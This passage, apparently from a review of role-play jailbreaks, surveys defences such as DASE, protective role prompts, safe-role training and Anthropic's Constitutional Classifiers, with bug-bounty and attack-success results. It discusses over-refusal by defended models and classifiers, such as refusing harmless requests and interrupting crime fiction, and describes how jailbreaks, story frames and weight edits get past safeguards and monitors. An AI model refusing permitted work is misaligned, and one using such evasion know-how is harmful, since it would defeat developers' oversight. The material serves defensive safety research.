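The penalty may also make characters less convincing when they refuse. The plain answer is usually a refusal in the assistant's voice, and KL divergence compares the whole reply, including its style. A model playing a villain might therefore drop the villain's voice and apologise as the assistant would. The researchers found almost no change in how well the models played characters, but they measured this on an ordinary role-play benchmark, not on refusals.

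### Refusing in character without retraining

A business that rents a model from another company usually can't change the model's weights, so Persona-Invariant Alignment, like activation capping, isn't available to it. *Stay in Character, Stay Safe* (Liao, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents DASE, a method designed for this situation. DASE gives the model written advice and examples before each reply, and improves them through two connected cycles.

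In the attacker's cycle, a language model writes questions meant to make a particular character say something unsafe or act out of character. When a question fails, the attacker revises its notes on what to try next. In the defender's cycle, another model plays the character and a judge checks its replies. When a reply fails, the defender updates its own notes and tries to rewrite the reply until the judge accepts it.

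The defender's notes contain general safety rules, rules for particular characters and a collection of accepted replies. When a new question arrives, the system adds the relevant rules and examples to the prompt. In one case, a user asks two characters for a poison, and both refuse in character. Freddy Krueger mocks the request as boring, and D'Artagnan, the musketeer, calls poison a coward's weapon.

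The judge scores each response for safety and for fidelity to the character. As with safe completions, the training objective multiplies the two scores, so a high score on one can't make up for a zero on the other. A generic refusal scores low because it breaks character, and a convincing portrayal of a villain scores low if it includes real instructions.

The table compares two commercial models with and without DASE. A higher score is better in every column.

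| Model | Role-play score | Refusals of direct harmful requests | Refusals of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 24.6 | 96.1% | 62.5% |
| Kimi-K2 with DASE | 35.4 | 97.4% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.4 | 97.2% | 79.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with DASE | 35.6 | 97.8% | 84.0% |

Safety and role-play scores both improved, which counts against the idea that making a model safer must make its role-play worse. The large role-play gain needs some caution, though, because both Liao and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues probably measured overlap with reference answers, as the SaRFT scores in the two studies match. On that measure, copying the style of the reference answers would raise DASE's score even if its characters were no more believable. When the researchers removed the example replies, Kimi-K2's score fell to 26.5, close to its starting score.

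The attacker contributed most of the protection against jailbreaks. Without it, Kimi-K2 refused 66.1% of them, compared with 78.3% for the full method, while its role-play score was almost the same. The notes are in plain language, so other models can use them too. When Kimi-K2 used notes developed with GPT-5.2, it refused 70.2% of the jailbreaks, more than without notes but fewer than with its own.

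### Giving the assistant a protective role

The next two methods use a role as the defence. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* by Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2026) begins with a short system prompt telling the model that it is a helpful and harmless assistant and also, privately, a mother and a school principal. The prompt adds that the model shouldn't give answers that go against the values of those roles.

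The researchers argue that a role can be more useful than a list of principles because it includes some sense of how to apply them. If a list omits a particular danger, a model that knows what mothers are like might still infer that a mother would object. The researchers chose these two roles by testing several candidates on Qwen3-8B. "Mother" worked better than the more abstract "parent", and letting the model choose its own role worked slightly worse than always using "mother".

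In the full method, two critics then read the answer, one as a mother and one as a principal. If either objects, it suggests a change and the model revises the answer. The main tests allowed two rounds of revision. The results below are the percentages of unsafe answers on WildJailbreak, a collection of attacks modelled on ones people have used.

| Model | No defence | Roles in prompt | Principles in prompt | Principles with critics | Roles with critics |
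|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.4% | 59.0% | 53.2% | 32.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma3-12B | 78.4% | 59.0% | 50.2% | 30.0% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% | 30.4% | 12.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 57.9% | 20.0% | 27.0% | 18.6% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 34.8% | 16.0% | 19.8% | 13.6% | 3.0% |

Most of DeepSeek's drop in unsafe answers, from 81.4% to 3.6%, came after the critics read the finished answers. The role prompt alone left 59.0% of the answers unsafe and did worse than a list of principles. The critics may have helped more because they hadn't been speaking as the character in the story, so they had no earlier lines to stay consistent with.

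The critics may also simply be stricter. A mother or a principal would probably object to much adult fiction, and the researchers note that the best roles mostly involve looking after children. Without a test on harmless stories, there is no way to tell how much of the advantage comes from better judgement and how much from rejecting more.

### Training the protective role into the model

A role set in a system prompt competes with any role the user assigns. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tried to train a safe role into the model instead. They train values and habits as well as refusals, which fits Marks and colleagues' proposal that post-training selects and refines a character.

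They began with a description of an honest, kind and capable fictional person. Qwen3-Max then answered questions as that person, including 300 items from a personality questionnaire, 60 from a Myers-Briggs test and 249 from a survey of people's values. They chose these sources because different characters would answer them differently. If R is a role, Q a question and A an answer, Bayes' rule gives

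P(R | Q, A) = P(A | Q, R) · P(R) / P(A | Q)

The researchers assume that the choice of question doesn't depend on the role. Suppose that, before we hear an answer, there is a 10% chance that the speaker is a safe character. We ask what to do with a lost wallet, and 60% of safe characters would give a certain answer, compared with 20% of all characters. If the speaker gives that answer, the chance rises to 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.2, or 30%. A question about the capital of France would leave it at 10%, because every character would give the same answer.

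The researchers also had Qwen3-Max turn the questionnaire items into everyday situations, such as an invitation to a neighbour's gathering, so that the target model wouldn't just learn to fill in questionnaires. They added 240 refusals of harmful requests, written in the safe character's voice. For comparison, they trained the same models on ordinary conversations and 240 refusals written without a character.

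One test forced the reply to begin with an agreeable phrase, which can get past training that mainly teaches a model how to start a refusal. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average attack success rate was 42.6% after ordinary refusal training and 16.5% after safe-role training. For Gemma-2-2B, the rates were 65.1% and 23.3%. Safe-role training therefore seems to have affected more than the opening words of these models' replies.

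Those results come from models that had only been through pre-training. Finished chatbots benefited less. With the forced opening, the attack success rate against the chatbot version of Qwen2.5-3B rose from 22.5% before any extra training to 28.6% after safe-role training. Pang and colleagues suggest that a finished chatbot already has a stable character that is difficult to change. The method might therefore work better early in post-training than as a later repair.

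They also compared training the model in the role with describing the role in the system prompt. On one small model, the average attack success rate was 37.2% with no defence, 33.0% with the prompt and 18.8% with the training. Training probably makes a role more durable, but the comparison used only that model and didn't include the critics that made Zhou and colleagues' method effective.

### New characters, subjects and plots

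A useful defence has to work on stories that its designers never saw. Li and colleagues tested with personas based on personality types, which they found with a different search method from the one used in training, so their results are good evidence of how the defence handles new characters. But the tests changed only the persona, and Chowdhury and colleagues found that a scenario with instructions on how to answer can remove most refusals without a persona.

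The method also assumes that the request still makes sense without the story. Suppose a customer has spent 20 messages discussing Viktor's stolen recipe and then asks him, "How much water did you use?" The question is vague and harmless on its own, and the danger comes from what the story has already established, so the model's plain answer doesn't help decide what Viktor should say.

DASE has less evidence on fiction than its title might suggest. The jailbreaks in the table were ciphers and requests hidden in computer code. Liao and colleagues list a role-play attack among their tests, but their main results don't include it. They also claim that the method works for unseen characters, but their transfer experiment moves the notes to another model, not to new characters.

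Pang and colleagues tested the safe role on new subjects as well as new formats. They kept about half of the harmful subjects out of training, then divided the attack success rate on those subjects by the rate on familiar ones. For Qwen2.5-3B on one collection, with a forced opening, this ratio was 0.86 after ordinary refusal training and 0.55 after safe-role training, so the behaviour learned from safe-role training carried over better to new subjects.

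Their tests with jailbreak templates shared online come closer to testing new story frames, because the refusal examples in training used plain questions. In these tests, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 30.1% of the time after ordinary refusal training and 13.7% after safe-role training. For the chatbot version of Qwen3-4B, however, safe-role training left the rate unchanged at 7.2%, while ordinary refusal training lowered it to 1.3%.

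Zhou and colleagues picked their roles using a different benchmark, so the attacks in WildJailbreak were new to the method. But WildJailbreak mixes many tactics, and the results don't separate the ones that tell a story. None of the four studies tested an attack over a long role-play, and Zhou and colleagues describe longer interactions as an open question.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

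GAO's investigators succeeded only when they adapted to each reply, so a defence needs to be tested against an attacker who can respond to it and, ideally, knows how it works.

Liao and colleagues' study comes closest to this. They saved the attacker's and defender's notes at several points during 1,000 rounds, then tested different combinations of them on 100 harmful questions each. The table shows the percentage of questions the defender refused.

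| Attacker's rounds | No defence | Defender, 250 rounds | Defender, 500 rounds | Defender, 750 rounds | Defender, 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 71% | 74% | 76% | 79% | 84% |
| 500 | 68% | 70% | 73% | 77% | 80% |
| 750 | 66% | 70% | 74% | 76% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 62% | 65% | 69% | 72% | 76% |

More rounds helped both the attacker and the defender. When they had the same number of rounds, the refusal rate stayed between 73% and 76%, so the defender roughly kept pace. After 1,000 rounds each, the defender still failed to refuse about a quarter of the questions. Some of those replies may have been harmless, because the test counted refusals, not harmful answers. The attacker learned from its failed attempts but apparently couldn't read the defender's notes. A person who obtained the system prompt might be able to read them.

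Li and colleagues trained the model against an adaptive attacker, which searched in each round for personas that worked on the current model. The personas in their final test came from a search against another model, Qwen3-Max. The 5.4% attack success rate therefore doesn't show how well the finished model would resist a new search aimed at it.

For role assignment, the researchers tested whether a model would notice harmful traits added to the description of its protective role. It detected all the obvious changes and missed 3 of 29 subtle ones. Detecting such changes is useful if somebody tampers with the system prompt, but an ordinary user can only write messages. A user who knew about the mother and the principal could keep changing a story until neither objected, and the study didn't test that.

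Pang and colleagues used the same phrase for every forced opening, so their results don't show what an attacker could do after studying the safe role.

### Harmless stories with dark subjects

A model could refuse every story without losing marks on most of these safety tests, and the same is true of the tests of Qin and colleagues' defence. Strengthening refusals can make a model much less useful, as when steering made Gemma decline most harmless requests in one kind of frame.

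Li and colleagues measured refusals on five collections of harmless requests. With training, the average refusal rate rose from 5.4% to 9.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 12.8% to 17.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. The increases are fairly modest, though the Llama model now refuses more than one harmless request in six. The collections contain mostly questions that look dangerous, such as ones with alarming words, rather than stories.

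Safe-role training reduced over-refusal compared with ordinary refusal training, but much of it remained. On a set of safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, Llama-3.1-8B fully answered 30.0% after ordinary refusal training and 54.0% after safe-role training, which is still low enough to frustrate many users. Much of this improvement seems to come from the everyday situations, since the model answered only 34.4% when the researchers left them out. The improvement came with a slight rise in the average success rate of attacks on the model, from 7.3% to 8.7%.

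DASE's role-play scores come from ordinary questions to characters, so a character who refuses every question would score poorly. Zhou and colleagues found little overall change in Qwen3-8B's performance on tests of abilities such as general knowledge and common sense. Neither study tested whether a model would still write a frightening but harmless scene.

A better test would use pairs of requests about the same characters, such as one for a scene in which Viktor threatens the old baker and another for a scene in which he recites the secret recipe. The model would have to write the first scene in full and keep the recipe out of the second, and human readers could judge whether Viktor was convincing in both. Researchers could also run a defended model on Yi and colleagues' villain benchmark. If its villains had become less selfish and deceitful, the training would have changed the characters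 as well as the model's limits.

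## Safeguards outside the model

Developers train a single model both to write a convincing villain and to keep him from revealing dangerous information. They can separate these tasks by adding a classifier, a separate program that reads the text and flags or blocks harmful content.

### Why a separate classifier can help

Suppose the bakery's chatbot has been playing Viktor, a thief, for 20 messages. Its next line has to fit how it has played him so far, and refusing would spoil the scene. A classifier has no role to keep up, so it only has to determine whether a stranger could bake the house rye from the text. The answer is the same whether Viktor or the old baker is speaking.

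A story can also mislead a separate classifier, because most of these classifiers are language models too. In Gao's tests, presenting harmful text as dialogue from a novel fooled general-purpose models far more often than a classifier trained for the task.

A classifier also suits a business that rents its model, as the bakery does, because the classifier only has to check the messages going into and out of the model.

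### Checking the request, the reply and the conversation

An input classifier checks what the user sends before the model answers. It can catch a plain request for the secret recipe, but a request for a story about an old baker and his apprentice gives it much less evidence, because the story could be a harmless scene or include the full recipe.

An output classifier checks the model's reply, so it can distinguish a harmless story from one that gives harmful instructions. Some output classifiers run while the model is still writing and can stop the reply after a character names the first ingredient. But a reply in a long story may make sense only with the rest of the conversation. If a customer asks Viktor, a baker in the story, how much water he used and he answers "480", the reply alone doesn't show what the number measures.

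A third kind, called an exchange classifier, reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it. It can connect the 480 to the water and the water to the stolen bread. This takes more computation, and the classifier also has to read the story frame, which might make it less accurate. It can also miss a recipe spread over several conversations.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

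Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe an input classifier and an output classifier that Anthropic trained from written rules about forbidden and permitted content. They call these rules a constitution, but they are separate from the document about Claude's character. Anthropic's summary for general readers, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

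The researchers had a model without safety training write requests and answers for every category on the list. They translated and reworded these examples and recast some in the style of known jailbreaks. They also used a model to generate new attacks, including some spanning several messages. The researchers then trained the classifiers on all this material and on ordinary harmless text.

The permitted half of the list is important for fiction. Sharma and colleagues found that describing permitted content was essential for limiting over-refusal. The bakery could forbid revealing the ingredient weights for its house rye and explicitly permit stories about bakers, thieves and stolen recipes.

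After each token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the reply. The user keeps whatever has already appeared, which can include part of a recipe if the software stops the reply late.

### Attempts to break the first system

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get past a prototype with a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a subject. The test had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, and none got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website.

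Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. The guarded model blocked 95% of automated attacks held out of training, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is few enough that chance could explain the increase. The classifiers also raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

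The 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the prototype that refused almost half of its traffic. The researchers tested the later version, which had the low refusal rate, with automated attacks.

On a sample of the participants' own attempts, a model without any safety training gave harmful answers only 16% of the time, partly because many participants had changed the questions into something milder. A model with only safety training did so 14% of the time. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The classifiers therefore provided most of the protection against these participants.

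In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent a total of about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic lists role-play among the most successful strategies, but doesn't report how many of the successes depended on it.

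The participants had some help that a real attacker wouldn't have. An automatic grader showed them whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week so that people could keep working on the same target.

### Does a partial success count?

The software developer Simon Willison objected to the goal of the first test. He argued that a jailbreak that gets answers to only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps in the protection.

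Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a complicated weapon takes many steps, and a beginner needs reliable help with each one. In a simple model, they assume an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step. If there are ten steps and the outcomes are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

This argument is reasonable for a long chemical process, although a real attacker could retry the steps that failed. It is less reassuring when someone wants a single fact from a story, as with the house rye, because a partial success may be enough.

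The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scale gives scores from 0 to 3 for how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of task it works for, and how easy it is to find and use. The first score matters most. The scale covers only hacking so far, and the Forum advises against relying on it while the group collects comments.

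### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that some attacks got past the first system because it checked requests and replies separately. They replaced both checks with a single exchange classifier, which reads the request and reply together. This improved protection but took 50% more compute, so they added a lighter first check that passes only suspicious conversations to the exchange classifier.

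In the final version, the first check is a probe, a small calculation on the hidden states that the chatbot already produces. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, where the system combines the probe's score with a full classifier's score.

The table compares the four designs. A serious failure is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

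| Design | Computing cost relative to the first | Serious failures | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is that the final system needs less extra computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the figure at about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the original.

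The evidence that the final system is safer is less certain because serious failures were so rare. There was only one in 198,000 attempts. The first design's failure rate would produce about 3.7 on average, so the result is encouraging but could be partly luck. The two-stage design's rate would produce 1.7, which is hardly different from one. The final system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak. With considerable effort and automated tools, experts outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design without a probe.

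The new design can't explain most of the 87% drop in refusal rate that Anthropic reports, from the original 0.38% to 0.05%, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of real traffic. Better training data or different thresholds might be responsible.

### Judging a story before it ends

A probe that checks a reply as the model writes it has to score an unfinished story. The two stories about the old baker could share the same first page before one of them lists the weights. If training labeled every token of the story with the weights harmful and every token of the other harmless, the probe would learn to give the shared page a 50% chance of being harmful.

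Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving some errors more weight than others. If z_t is the probe's score at token t, averaged with the scores just before it, the weight of an error there is

w_t = e^(z_t/τ) / Σ e^(z_k/τ)

where the sum covers all the positions and τ controls how uneven the weights are. Suppose τ is 1 and the scores at three points in a story are −2, −2 and 3. The weights are then about 0.7%, 0.7% and 98.7%. Training concentrates on the point where the probe is most confident of harm, so the probe can treat the shared page as harmless with almost no penalty. If a harmless story gets one high score, that mistake receives nearly all the weight, which discourages false alarms.

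The averaging covers 16 tokens during training, so a single alarming word shouldn't be enough to stop a scene.

Anthropic argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its hidden states. This is plausible, but the frames in Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments weakened the usual harm signal where the answer began. Cunningham and colleagues' probe uses every layer and checks throughout the reply, so it may find signs of harm elsewhere. Probes that used fewer layers did worse. In these tests, Cunningham's team cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens (about 15,000 words), which a long role-play can easily exceed.

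### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a harmful request, and a classifier catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless conversations. In a million conversations, 100 are harmful and the classifier catches 95. It also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged conversations are harmful.

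The same classifier, with the same accuracy, would look excellent in a test where half of the conversations were harmful, because more than 99% of its flags would be right.

With a false-flag rate of 0.05%, about five harmless conversations would be flagged for each harmful one. Cunningham and colleagues' refusal rate is close to that, but they measured it per query, and a role-play contains many queries. If each message had an independent 0.05% chance of a false flag, a 40-message story would have about a 2% chance of at least one interruption.

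A two-stage system makes false alarms less disruptive because only the second stage can stop the story. When the first stage wrongly flags a story, the user doesn't notice.

### Crime fiction

False alarms affect some users more than others. Crime fiction is full of weapons, poisons and people who want to hurt somebody, so harmless crime stories probably resemble harmful requests more than most conversations do.

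Suppose 10,000 of the million conversations are crime stories, and 2,000 of the 5,000 false flags are in them. The classifier then interrupts 20% of crime stories and about 0.3% of everything else. The average is still 0.5%, so a company that looked only at the average wouldn't notice how often the classifier interrupts crime writers.

These numbers are invented. The closest real evidence is from Sharma and colleagues, whose classifiers increased false flags more noticeably on harmless chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic. The same might happen with fiction about a chemist.

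A classifier for chemical weapons should still flag much less crime fiction than the standard moderation tools that flagged so much of the fiction in WildChat, because it doesn't need to flag threats and murders that contain no usable chemistry. A developer could check this by measuring false flags on crime stories separately, and could reduce them by adding more such stories to the permitted examples.

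### Watching accounts over time

A company has to look at the whole account to catch a recipe spread over several conversations. In a 2025 safeguards plan, Anthropic describes using more powerful classifiers to look for jailbreaks after a conversation has taken place. It expects people seeking help with a weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which would give investigators time to notice them. OpenAI says it has improved how GPT-6 Astra's safeguards handle context from different conversations.

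Repeated flags are much stronger evidence than one. With the invented rates above, an ordinary user with ten conversations has roughly a 1 in 300,000 chance of getting three or more false flags, while a crime writer with ten stories has about a 1 in 3 chance. A rule that suspended people after three flags would wrongly suspend few ordinary users but many crime writers, so a person should read the conversations before any suspension.

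Anthropic's monitoring uncovered the espionage campaign that used Claude Code. But *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a May 2026 New York Times article published in The Spokesman-Review, says experts consider monitoring flawed because there is so much activity to track and companies are reluctant to ban legitimate users. Suspension can also come too late, as it did in GAO's test.

### Stricter rules for some subjects and users

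Companies can accept more false alarms where a missed attack could be catastrophic. *Anthropic says these topics are too dangerous* (2026), a press report on the model Claude Fable 5, describes classifiers that broadly block certain subjects. Anthropic said they were stricter than it would like and that they raised false alarms in fewer than 5% of sessions in testing. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

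The reason for such caution is that Mythos 5 without safeguards could, in Anthropic's judgment, significantly help well-resourced attackers. This assessment is in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's report on the models' abilities and risks. According to Anthropic's transparency pages, the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5.

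Strict classifiers can become less intrusive. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on that model's system card, reports that safety classifiers triggered 5% of the time on the FrontierBench benchmark, down from 42%, with little change in resistance to attacks. Users who need blocked hacking functions for legitimate work can apply for an exemption.

OpenAI also restricts access by user. When it launched GPT-6 Astra, it blocked advanced hacking functions for the public and planned to give trusted users access to more of them, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI says Astra applies its safety limits for users under 18 more consistently.

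Identity checks help against false pretexts, because a real security tester can verify her job once and then work without constant refusals. They do little for requests openly presented as fiction, and crime fiction's usual subjects are too varied for a company to run an access program for each.

### How well the safeguards hold up

Outside testers have found that these protections are improving but can still be broken. Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2025 that his team had broken every model it had tested. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) compares two models released six months apart. The first took about 10 minutes to break with an attack that was already public, and the second took more than seven hours. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort.

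This protection covers only some subjects. On one model, Davies's team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. He attributes the difference to how much companies invest in guarding against particular risks, and found that a model's general ability had little to do with it. A user who asks for help with fraud through a story may therefore meet much weaker safeguards than one who asks about a biological weapon, even on the same chatbot.

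The newest claims come mostly from the developers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles difficult requests more safely than its predecessor, including those where the danger comes from the wider context. Defending against jailbreaks that use long stories requires this ability, but outsiders would need to test the model on such stories to know how much it helps.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an independent index that could make such claims easier to compare. It combines how often models refuse harmful requests with how often they answer harmless ones, so a model can't get the best score by refusing everything. One of its five tests checks whether models still refuse when common jailbreak techniques are used. The index leaves out subjects where the right response is a matter of judgement, so it probably misses much of the difficulty with fiction.

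### Models that people run themselves

All of these safeguards depend on a company that controls the user's access to the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where there is no account to suspend and no classifier unless the user installs one. Artificial Analysis tests open models without classifiers because a motivated person could use them that way.

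This especially affects role-play, because it was such a common use of open models on OpenRouter. A company that hosts an open model can still check conversations, but users who dislike the interruptions can switch to a private copy.

The model's safety training remains in the downloaded copy, but the user can remove that too. The head of an AI security company told the New York Times that removing it was very complicated a year earlier and now takes only a phone. Davies reports much less progress in protecting models when attackers can change their weights, and AISI calls open-weight models "particularly hard to safeguard against misuse", as quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The model's knowledge is then the main limit on what a private user can get from a story.
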